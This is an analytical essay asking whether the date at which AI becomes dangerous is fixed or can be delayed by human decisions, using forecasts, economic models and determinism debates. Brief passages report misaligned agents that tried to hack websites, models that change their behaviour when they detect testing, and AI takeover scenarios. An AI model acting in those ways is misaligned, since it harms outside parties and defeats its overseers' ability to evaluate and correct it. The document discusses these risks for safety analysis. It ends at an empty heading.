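# Is the deadline for AI alignment fixed, or set by human decisions?

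## The argument from a deadline and its unstated premise

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. Many of the people who work on it believe they must solve it before AI becomes capable enough for a misaligned system to cause a catastrophe. Developers, the investors who fund them and the governments that regulate them could in principle delay this deadline by slowing AI development, but people who work on alignment often speak of it as fixed. What anyone should do about the deadline depends heavily on whether it is fixed or open to choice.

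### Alignment and the dangerous level

Alignment is hard because developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on a measurable objective, which captures only part of what the developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of training that rewards a model for predicting the next word when the company wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information. Developers then add safety training, but it may not carry over to every situation. For example, users can sometimes get around a safeguard by writing in a language that was rare in the training data.

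Alignment remains unsolved, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes one company leader's admission that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

The danger from a misaligned system, one that pursues objectives nobody intended, also depends on how capable the system is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that developers may still be able to control such a system through other safety measures. It adds in a footnote that whether these measures are enough depends on the system's capability, and that researchers dispute whether any would be enough for a highly capable one.

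In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes that AI reaches the dangerous level of capability once it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, people are safe because AI cannot take over, but afterward they are safe only if it does not choose to. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, instead describes the level that worries him in terms of skill. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once.

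Speaking of "the date" is a useful simplification, since these two definitions may not pick out the same year. Carlsmith's definition also covers several different cases: a single AI might be able to take over alone, a group of AIs might manage it only by coordinating, or many AIs might each take some power without coordinating until humans had none left. People might also reach any of these points without noticing.

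The order of events matters because some mistakes may be impossible to fix. If a developer misaligns a weak system and it does something bad, people notice and retrain it or switch it off. If the system can overpower its operators, there may be nobody in a position to correct the same mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky states this in its starkest form in *AGI ruin*, an essay first published in 2022, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because failure there would kill everyone.

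Carlsmith accepts the basic point but thinks people often overstate it. Developers can still learn from smaller failures, and might, for example, catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that. People also sometimes get a complex technical project right the first time. They landed on the Moon by practising in conditions that were safer than the real thing but similar enough to it. His main worry is that safe practice with weaker AI may not be similar enough.

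Recent evidence is mixed on whether developers can find and correct misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. People could still contain these failures, and so could learn from them. But they also report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, so developers may not see the faults they need to correct.

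### The argument, step by step

Call the date at which AI first reaches the dangerous level the capability deadline, or T_c. Call the date at which good enough alignment methods are ready the alignment date, or T_a. The argument then runs:

1. AI will reach the dangerous level at T_c.
2. Alignment methods good enough for such a system will be ready at T_a.
3. If T_a falls after T_c, a catastrophe is likely.
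4. Nobody can move T_c.
5. So the only remedy is to bring T_a forward.

People who use the argument also believe that T_a is on course to come after T_c, since otherwise there would be nothing to remedy.

T_c depends mostly on the work of a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. These developers rely on compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems, and on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same capability from less compute. A newer influence is automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect AI to run the whole process without people in 2027 or 2028. Automated research could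 bring T_c closer. It also makes early mistakes harder to get rid of, because a misaligned agent that helps train its successor could pass on the misalignment.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but might also be much further off. Forecasts like this one depend on assumptions about what people will do in the meantime.

T_a is harder to estimate. Nobody can test an alignment method on a system that does not exist yet, so there can be no decisive evidence beforehand about how difficult alignment is, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes. The same paper reports that many commentators think alignment research is moving substantially more slowly than AI capability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could lie anywhere from very easy to impossible. If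 it is impossible, T_a never comes, and the argument's advice to hurry is useless.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, gives a version of the argument with dates. Interpretability research tries to understand what goes on inside an AI model, which would help developers find misalignment that tests miss. Amodei bet strongly that it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, but he thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, powerful AI could arrive before interpretability is reliable, and he called the situation a race. This gap corresponds only roughly to the gap between T_a and T_c, because interpretability is only one part of alignment and, as he stressed, partial progress helps too.

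People hold the third premise, that a late T_a probably means catastrophe, with very different degrees of confidence. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain with present techniques. Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that the default path is safe but people cannot know this in advance. Even a modest chance of an irreversible catastrophe is enough reason to want alignment ready first, so the argument does not depend on Yudkowsky's level of confidence.

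### The premise that usually goes unsaid

The first three premises support only the claim that T_a should come no later than T_c. The conclusion "speed up alignment, since nothing else will help" also requires the premise that T_c is fixed. People who use the argument often leave this premise unstated.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is a clear example. The company wrote that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. It therefore set up a team to solve the core technical problem within four years and pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date. The announcement does not discuss building superintelligence later. The closest it comes is a footnote saying that, if the effort falls short, OpenAI hopes its findings will let the company and the wider community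 "plan appropriately". OpenAI has since disbanded the team.

Other statements of the problem do not need a fixed date. *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* quotes Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares as saying that developers must align an AI "Before" it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold "After". This claim is only about the order of events, so its truth does not depend on whether "After" begins in 2029 or 2129.

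People who openly defend the fourth premise tend to defend something weaker. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot just decide not to build dangerous AI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading and improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could as well. But he also writes that if all the powerful actors held back together, this "just delays this time limit", and a delay is a change in T_c. He denies that restraint could remove the deadline, short of a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth.

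Amodei's position has a similar structure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because if one company holds back, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies hold back, authoritarian countries will carry on. In the next paragraph he says democracies could get a "slight moderation" by denying authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment to make them. This would slow those countries by a few years, and democracies could spend some of that lead on building powerful AI more carefully. In the 2025 essay he thought a lead of even one or two years could decide whether interpretability was ready in time.

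So neither of them really holds that T_c is immovable, only that nobody can move it very far or that moving it will not be enough. That may well be right, but it depends on how long the delay is compared with the gap between T_c and T_a. A two-year delay would cover most of the gap if T_a is three years behind T_c, but little of it if T_a is thirty years behind.

Other writers start from the same worry and reach a different conclusion. Since nobody knows how hard alignment will be, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends preparing to pause AI development for a long time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that a single, centralised project should forecast whether alignment will be ready before smarter-than-human AI arrives, and perhaps halt if it won't be. In *On restraining AI development for the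 sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) counts the ability to restrain AI development as a separate safety factor, alongside progress on safety and the ability to judge risk. He thinks people arguing about restraint sometimes don't address directly enough the basic point that safety work takes time. The option of slowing down is not new, but Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed or ignored it.

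### A gap of three years

Suppose, for illustration, that T_c is the end of 2029 and T_a is the end of 2032. On this course, the world would spend three years with AI that could cause a catastrophe but without an adequate way to align it.

Let *a* be the number of years by which people bring alignment forward, and *d* the number of years by which they delay dangerous capability. They close the gap if

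*a* + *d* ≥ 3.

The premise that nobody can move T_c sets *d* = 0, so *a* must be at least 3. Without that premise, a three-year delay would also be enough, as would a one-year delay combined with finishing alignment two years sooner.

It helps to turn the years into speeds. Counting from the end of 2026, dangerous capability is three years away and alignment is six. For the two to arrive together, each would have to proceed at these speeds, on average, relative to its present course:

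| Both arrive at the end of | Alignment research | Capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2 times as fast | unchanged |
| 2030 | 1.5 times as fast | 75% of its speed |
| 2031 | 1.2 times as fast | 60% of its speed |
| 2032 | unchanged | 50% of its speed |

Relying on alignment research alone means doing six years of it in three, while relying on delay alone means halving the pace of capability progress for six years. Someone who doubts that either is possible might still think that a combination in one of the middle rows is.

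The table assumes that the two dates are independent, but they probably are not. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people point AI at a goal probably also helps them make it more capable. If so, an effort to bring T_a forward could also bring T_c forward.

Delay could have a similar problem if alignment depends on help from more capable AI, because slowing capability would then also slow alignment. OpenAI's plan in 2023, for example, was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the work. If each year of delay in T_c pushed T_a back by six months, closing a three-year gap by delay alone would take six years instead of three. Carlsmith, who wants AI to do much of this research, still thinks the amount of time matters, since automated researchers need time as well.

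Doubting the fourth premise raises three questions. Can anyone move T_c, and if so, who, and by how much? Would moving it help, given what else a delay would change? And have the people who argue from a deadline overlooked this option, or did they consider it and decide it would not work?

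## What it means for a date to be fixed, caused by people, or open to choice

An engineer at an AI company, the company's board and the US government all face the same date, T_c, but they differ greatly in how far they can move it. Economists call a quantity *exogenous* for an agent if nothing the agent can do changes it, and *endogenous* if the agent's choices help to determine it. The price of bread is exogenous for a shopper and endogenous for a supermarket chain.

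### Exogenous for whom

Nobody knows when T_c will be, so an agent who influences it changes a spread of probabilities rather than a known date. Let P(*t*; *o*) be the probability that AI reaches the dangerous level by date *t* if the agent takes option *o*. T_c is exogenous for that agent if

P(*t*; *o*₁) = P(*t*; *o*₂)

for every date *t* and every pair of options open to the agent. If even one option would give a different distribution, T_c is endogenous for the agent.

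A date can be uncertain whether or not anyone can change it. Astronomers may be unsure whether a comet will arrive in March or April, but the date is still exogenous for them. Tenants facing eviction may know the exact day, but the council that set it could change it by a vote. So even if forecasts of T_c differ by decades, that doesn't show that anyone can influence it.

The definition also concerns effects on T_c, not evidence about it. If an engineer resigns because she has seen alarming results inside her company, people who hear about it may sensibly conclude that T_c is closer than they thought, but her resignation does not bring it closer.

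The definition covers every option an agent has, including those the agent has never considered. If a legislature gives a regulator the power to delay large training runs, T_c can become endogenous for the regulator that day, even if the regulator still believes that nobody can affect it.

Strictly speaking, T_c is exogenous for hardly anyone in the field, because almost everyone affects it slightly. Suppose that 10,000 people share equally in the work of making AI more capable, and that the dangerous level is three years away. If one of them resigns and nobody replaces her, progress slows by one part in 10,000 and T_c comes about two and a half hours later. She might delay it more by campaigning. If she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading a government to impose a one-year delay, the expected delay is almost nine hours. For most purposes she can still treat the date as exogenous.

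A company has more influence, but perhaps less than its size suggests. T_c is the date at which AI *first* reaches the dangerous level anywhere, so it is the earliest of the dates at which the various developers would get there:

T_c = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Suppose the leading developer would reach the dangerous level in December 2029 and the runner-up in March 2030. If the leader stops and the runner-up carries on at the same pace, T_c moves by three months, the length of the leader's lead. T_c does not move if only the runner-up stops. Real developers copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so a company that stopped might slow its rivals down or speed them up. Still, the formula explains why a company can do a large share of the world's AI development and have little power over T_c.

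Suppose the leader is in one country and the runner-up in another, and no developer elsewhere would reach the dangerous level before December 2032. If only the leader's government halts development, the deadline comes three months later. If only the other government does, the deadline doesn't change. If both do, it comes three years later, which gives alignment enough time in the earlier example, where it was ready at the end of 2032.

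Only the two governments acting together can choose for both to stop, so T_c can be nearly exogenous for each government but endogenous for the pair. Each may also have incentives to continue whatever the other does, but these don't change what the two could do jointly.

### Four claims about a date

People who disagree about whether T_c is fixed often run together four claims:

- People cause the date.
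- Someone could change it.
- Someone could change it by enough to matter.
- Someone will change it.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, because people can sometimes change a date they did not cause. Suppose a huge comet is on course for Earth and is too heavy for any rocket to shift. People did not cause the date of impact and cannot change it, so all four claims are false. If the comet were much smaller and people had thirty years' warning, a space agency might be able to push it off course, even though people still would not have caused the date.

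A wheat farmer is in the opposite position. The market price of wheat comes largely from what people do, such as farmers planting and selling and millers buying. But a farmer who grows 500 tonnes, when the world harvests roughly 800 million, cannot noticeably raise the price by keeping her crop in the barn. A government could raise it by buying a fifth of the harvest, and farmers could raise it if enough of them held back their crops together.

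Whether people can change a date, whether they can change it by enough to matter, and whether they will are separate questions. Suppose the council plans to evict the tenants on 1 June, but they need three more months to find somewhere to live. If the law limits extensions to two weeks, the council can change the date but not by enough to help. If the law allows six months, the council can give the tenants the time they need but may still refuse, so they should ask for an extension while preparing to leave by 1 June.

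People cause T_c, since they design the chips, pay for the data centres and write the training code. But as the example of the wheat farmer shows, billions of individual decisions can produce an outcome that no single person can change. So the fact that people cause T_c doesn't establish that they can choose to delay it, though critics of the deadline argument sometimes infer this.

T_c can be open to choice even if companies and governments will not slow down. A council that refuses to postpone an eviction had the power to postpone it, and the tenants can reasonably blame it for refusing. Similarly, if the US and Chinese governments could together delay dangerous AI by five years and choose not to, their choice reflects what they want, which persuasion or a frightening accident might change.

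Amodei's claim that slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" mixes what people could do with what they will do. His prediction that other companies will carry on is a good reason to think that no single company could change T_c by much, but for all the companies and their governments together, it is only a prediction about their own behaviour.

How much delay is "enough to matter" depends on the gap between T_c and T_a. Nobody knows the gap, so the useful question is how much a delay of a given length would improve the odds.

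### Whether a technology comes, and when

The word "inevitable" also causes confusion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". This does not contradict his view that chip restrictions could provide some extra time, because an event can be certain to happen without having a fixed date. Death is inevitable, for example, but medical care can often delay it.

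The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. In his example, it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

In the same essay he states the technological completion conjecture, the best-known argument that technologies of this sort will arrive in the end. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ..." will be obtained sooner or later. By a possible technology he means one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Some later versions are worded less carefully. *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry from the effective altruism community, drops the words "important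 basic" and so extends the claim to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow.

Bostrom argues that a technology gets easier to develop even if nobody funds research on it, because progress elsewhere in science produces better instruments and understanding. Eventually a tiny effort is enough to complete it, or somebody reaches the same capability by another route.

He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop something but never do so, even though science in general continued, for example because a worldwide ban on dangerous AI held permanently. Anyone who believes such a ban could last forever therefore has to reject the conjecture or make an exception to it, while anyone who wants only a delay can accept it in full.

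That is because the conjecture contains no dates. It implies that people will eventually have each important capability, but it puts no limit on how long that will take. It would be equally true whether AI reached the dangerous level in 2029 or in 2329. Bostrom says that people might get some capabilities sooner by directing research funding one way rather than another. He also allows that in a re-run of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time, or not at all.

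If alignment is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture covers it too. Both T_c and T_a are then certain to arrive, provided that science continues, but the conjecture doesn't determine which comes first, and the deadline argument is entirely about that order. The proviso also matters more for T_a, because if T_c comes first and a misaligned AI kills everyone, human science will have ended and T_a may never come. Bostrom writes that what happens once people have these capabilities may depend on the order in which they develop them.

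### Technological determinism

The claim that T_c is fixed often rests on a broader view of history, in which technology advances by its own logic and people adapt to it. Scholars call such views technological determinism. The start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, holds a strong version. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. It argues that people can put up barriers, but will end up developing roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose.

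The political scientist Allan Dafoe sorted the various forms of determinism in a 2015 paper. He later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and in February 2025 he discussed them again in relation to AI in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Some of the theorists he describes, writing between the 1960s and the 1980s, treated technology almost as an agent. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", with people as its cogs. A later generation, the social constructivists, replied that anyone who studies the history of an invention closely finds people with interests and ideas arguing about what to build, and no Machine directing them. For example, nobody knew in advance what a bicycle would look like, and early designers had competing visions.

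Dafoe distinguishes several theories that go under the name of determinism, and most of them turn out to have little bearing on T_c:

- *Technological politics* is the idea that people build their political aims into the things they design. Planners gave Paris long straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly.
- *Technological momentum* is the tendency of a large system to keep going once people have sunk money and skill into it. American cities that grew up around the car are now hard to convert for walking.
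- *Unintended consequences* are the effects nobody foresaw, which may push society from one accident to the next without anybody choosing the direction.
- *Military–economic adaptationism*, Dafoe's own theory, is that competition between groups forces them to adopt whatever technology gives an advantage, or to lose out to groups that do.

Technological politics and unintended consequences concern what a technology does to society once it exists. Both ideas may well be true, but they do not help to date its arrival. Momentum is more relevant. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres will find it expensive to leave them idle, so a slowdown becomes more costly as investment grows. Delay should therefore become harder, though not necessarily impossible.

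Competition is the most serious candidate. Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Japan stayed out of the arms race for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and Japan industrialised rapidly over the next few decades. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese really did choose, but that their choice was "time limited" because it could last only until the West forced a different one on them. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, added that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island.

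Japan's case supports the view that one country cannot stay behind forever while others advance, but it gives less support to the view that dates are fixed. Japan kept away from modern weapons for two hundred years, far longer than most people who want to slow AI are asking for, until another government decided to send a fleet. Japan was also refusing a technology that other countries already had, whereas nobody has dangerous AI yet. The question for AI is therefore whether all the leading countries could hold back at once, and we can't settle that from Japan's experience.

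In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that the structure of world politics affects how much states compete, which in turn affects how willing leaders are to pass policies that speed up the adoption of new technology. They studied the adoption of technologies, not their invention, so the result applies to T_c only by analogy. Still, it suggests that if competition drives AI development, the pace of AI depends on how threatened governments feel by each other, which they can partly change.

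Dafoe's other argument does concern dates. The basic ideas behind training neural networks existed long before they were much use, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap enough, any doctoral student could try them, and somebody was bound to notice how well they worked. So a breakthrough has a "time window", which cannot open before the computing power is available, and the breakthrough is unlikely to come long after that. This is a good reason to doubt that a single laboratory's decision to stop would make much difference. But because the window opens when computing becomes cheap, anything that changed the price or supply of computing power would also move the window.

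Whether a date seems open to choice also depends on the timescale. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study individual decisions usually find that people had a choice, while those who study centuries usually find broad patterns that no one chose. He thinks each group may be right about its own scale. The gap between T_c and T_a may be only a few years. Dafoe points out that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within a decade of the Second World War. That interruption is a small dip on a chart of two centuries, but a decade's delay in T_c would be more than three times the gap in the earlier example.

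The kind of determinism that would fix a date is the belief that progress follows a mathematical law. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this idea to the historian Henry Adams, who started from the rate at which coal production doubled and by 1909 was predicting that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The best-known modern version is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. He accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that a steeper curve always follows, so technology as a whole grows exponentially. From this he derives a date in the mid-2040s for the merging of human and artificial intelligence, which he has called humanity's "destiny".

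A smooth curve can be useful for forecasting without being a law that holds regardless of what people do. Fisher and Severini give the example of Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who believed in S-curves and in 2005 fitted one to the spread of the internet. He expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. They also cite research from 2020 on how hard it has become to find new ideas, which estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that is right, a steady line on a chart of technical progress is the result of people putting in more and more effort, and they could put in less.

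Mechanize does not go as far as Kurzweil. It says that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", which concedes that they delay it. Somebody who thinks that alignment could be ready three years after T_c wants only a delay. Other replies to Mechanize dispute the inevitability itself. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but objects that this could change and that a more coordinated civilisation could choose its path. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people have steered technology before. These objections matter for whether humanity could avoid a technology permanently, but they are not needed to show that it could postpone one.

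Determinism about history is the view that earlier causes fully settle what happens. It does not imply fatalism, the view that the same thing would happen whatever people did, because people's decisions are among the causes. Even if the councillors' upbringing and the town's finances completely explain the council's vote, the eviction date still depends on that vote. Saying that T_c is exogenous for everybody is fatalism about T_c, which a determinist can reject.

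This way of talking also raises a political worry. Dotson (2015), who studies how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, notes that scholars have long seen an antidemocratic slant in determinism. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that people who want AI restricted and people who want it accelerated both describe its path as predetermined, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider. Dafoe's answer is that it does no good to encourage efforts that the system will fully counteract, and that people need a realistic idea of where their efforts will have lasting effects. He is right that some efforts are futile, but identifying them takes evidence about each particular effort, which a general belief in determinism cannot provide.

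How much the deadline argument must assume depends on who is supposed to act on it. If it is advice to a single researcher choosing what to work on, it only has to assume that she personally can do little about T_c, which is nearly always true whatever theory of history one holds. If it is advice to the world, it has to make the very strong claim that no company, government or group of governments could delay T_c by long enough to help. Neither Bostrom's conjecture nor Dafoe's theory of competition implies that claim, and Mechanize denies at least part of it.

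### Why a forecast is not enough for a decision

Suppose a respected forecaster announces that there is a 50% chance of dangerous AI by a certain year. It sounds like a fact about the technology, but it also contains a guess about what people will do. Say the forecaster thinks that there is a 20% chance of an effective slowdown, and that dangerous AI is 10% likely to arrive by that year with a slowdown and 60% likely without one. The overall chance is then

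0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 2% + 48% = 50%.

The 10% and the 60% are conditional forecasts, and each applies only if its assumption about the slowdown is true. The 50% is an average of the two, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each course is. Bostrom made a similar point when he wrote that people need better predictions of the form "if x is done, y will result". Some AI forecasters state that they assume no deliberate slowdown, so their forecasts are equivalent to the 60%. If a slowdown then happens and the AI does not arrive, that does not make their forecasts wrong.

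A government deciding whether to impose the slowdown should compare 60% with 10%, and conclude that a slowdown would cut the chance of early arrival by 50 percentage points. The mixture doesn't help with this decision and can mislead the government in several ways.

The most obvious error is to reason that the chance is 50%, so a slowdown is pointless because the AI may well arrive anyway. This assumes that the chance is the same with or without a slowdown. A less obvious error is to treat 50% as the chance without a slowdown. The government would then think that a slowdown cuts the chance by 40 points, from 50% to 10%. If it considered a slowdown worthwhile only for a cut of at least 45 points, it would reject one that actually meets that threshold.

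A government may also take too much reassurance from the 50%, which is below 60% partly because the government itself might act. If officials relax and rule out a slowdown, the 20% chance of one falls to zero and the overall chance rises to 60%. A councillor would make a similar mistake by voting for the eviction because it was likely, when the people who thought it likely were mostly predicting the councillors' votes.

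For someone with no influence over the slowdown, on the other hand, the mixture is a perfectly good number. A researcher choosing between a two-year and a six-year project has to allow for the slowdown happening and for its not happening, in proportion to how likely each is. She is in the position of the tenant who is packing. In between are people who can make a slowdown somewhat more or less likely. If *p* is the probability of an effective slowdown, the overall chance of early arrival is 60% − 50% × *p*, so each extra percentage point of *p* takes off half a point. With the forecaster's numbers, different people would compare the following:

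| Who is deciding | Chance of early arrival if they do not act | Chance if they do |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher with no influence on a slowdown | 50% | 50% |
| A campaign that would raise the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 24% | 50% | 48% |
| A government whose attempt at a slowdown would work half the time | 60% | 35% |
| Governments that could together guarantee a slowdown | 60% | 10% |

The last two rows assume no slowdown unless these governments act. The third row is probably the most realistic for a government, because a government can only choose to *try* to slow AI down. It might pass a law that companies evade, or find that development has moved abroad. If the attempt fails half the time, the chance of early arrival is 35%, halfway between 10% and 60%, and the benefit of trying is 25 percentage points instead of 50. One adviser may say that the policy would work and another that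 the government should not count on it, and both may be right.

The conditional numbers also have to describe what a slowdown would *cause*. Governments are most likely to step in when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so dangerous AI may tend to arrive fairly soon in those cases. Someone who looked only at how often early arrival followed a slowdown might conclude that slowdowns don't work, or even speed things up. In the same way, towns send more firefighters to bigger fires, so fires with more firefighters tend to do more damage. To get the 10%, the forecaster has to estimate how much later the same AI would arrive, in the same circumstances, if the government stepped in.

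## The inputs that set the date: compute, money, ideas and automated research

To estimate how much later dangerous AI would arrive under a slowdown, a forecaster needs to know how AI gets more capable. In outline, money buys chips, electricity and staff. Developers use these for experiments and large training runs. The experiments lead to better algorithms, and a large training run with good algorithms produces a more capable model. Different people make the decisions at each step, and some decisions take effect within days while others take years.

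### From money to a trained model

The boards of large technology companies set investment budgets about once a year, while developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on outside investors. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of this spending is for AI.

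Companies have also committed to heavy future spending. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count for those four companies and Oracle. The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of commitments in a securities filing. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Contracts like these make it difficult to cut spending suddenly, but they also put companies at serious financial risk if their revenue stops growing.

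AI companies can't turn money into working chips quickly. Chip makers decide how many chips to produce, utilities decide when to connect a data centre, and local governments decide whether to allow one. National governments can restrict who buys the chips. A company that orders a large new training system may wait a year or two before it has better models, so a budget cut in 2027 would mostly affect the models of 2028 and 2029. Hiring is quicker, but few people have the right experience.

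Once the chips are running, the company's leaders divide them among serving customers, research experiments, large training runs and safety work. They can reallocate them within days, although the results take longer. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months.

Researchers then choose which ideas to test. They need compute to learn whether an idea is any good, and the compute is useless without ideas to test (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). The developer can use the resulting model internally before releasing anything. T_c is the date when the model exists, so AI could reach the dangerous level before the public knows about it.

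### Halving the growth of compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned much of this chain into a mathematical model. They measure capability by the *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

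Their first equation links the time horizon *Y* to training compute *C*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

Here *A* stands for the quality of the algorithms. If *A* doubles, a developer gets as much from its chips as it would previously have got from twice as many. The second equation describes how quickly *A* improves:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*E* is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and λ controls how much extra progress comes from extra experiments. β controls how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms can improve by a steady percentage each year only if developers keep increasing *E*. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. The researchers calculate that *A* adjusts to a change in *E* over months, because compute is growing so fast.

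Putting the equations together, and assuming that developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, they get

growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of research compute,

where research compute means training and experiments combined. Since both growth rates were steady from 2019 to 2025, they infer that *c* is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon therefore halves too.

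The doubling time has shortened since then. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised their estimates of it, with Kokotajlo putting it at four months and Lifland at 4.5 months. At Lifland's figure, eight doublings take three years and multiply the time horizon by 256, which is roughly the ratio of a working year to a working day. If compute growth halved today, each doubling would take nine months and all eight would take six years.

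Suppose AI becomes dangerous after those eight doublings, counted from the end of 2026. Halving the growth of compute would then move T_c from the end of 2029 to the end of 2032, which happens to be when alignment was ready in the earlier example.

A slowdown that starts later would delay T_c less. If the rate of progress halved after two years at full speed, the remaining year of progress would take two years, so T_c would move by one year instead of three. A slowdown that begins with investors takes a year or two to reach the research, so on this timetable it would lose much of its effect.

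### Progress measured against spending

Whitfill and colleagues also found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The time horizon grew exponentially over time but roughly in proportion to compute, so ten times the compute went with tasks about ten times as long. On this view, the exponential growth mostly reflects companies spending exponentially more.

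If that is right, the curve can't continue for long without extraordinary sums of money. Capital spending of $740 billion would reach about $4.3 trillion in 2029 if it kept growing by 80% a year. Compute can grow faster than budgets because chips get better, but at some point investors will probably stop multiplying their spending.

Any two quantities that grow exponentially will seem to move together, whether or not one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues tried a different comparison. They looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had each used the same algorithms at several sizes. Larger models had longer time horizons, and the relationship was close to what the theory predicts. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, and about 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute.

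This is decent evidence that compute matters, but the researchers don't consider it decisive. They had only two families of models, and the gains seemed to tail off somewhat for the largest models. If this continues, progress will slow even if compute keeps growing at its present rate.

They then asked what would happen if OpenAI followed its own spending projections, under which compute keeps growing at about the usual rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins.

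Those dates come from the older, slower trend, and the researchers call the scenario mainly illustrative. With a shorter doubling time, AI would pass more of the milestones before 2028 and the delays would be smaller. But a company's plan to increase its spending less quickly is enough to cause the slowdown in this scenario, without any treaty or regulation. So even a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown has to include a guess about what boards and investors will decide.

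### If investment fell

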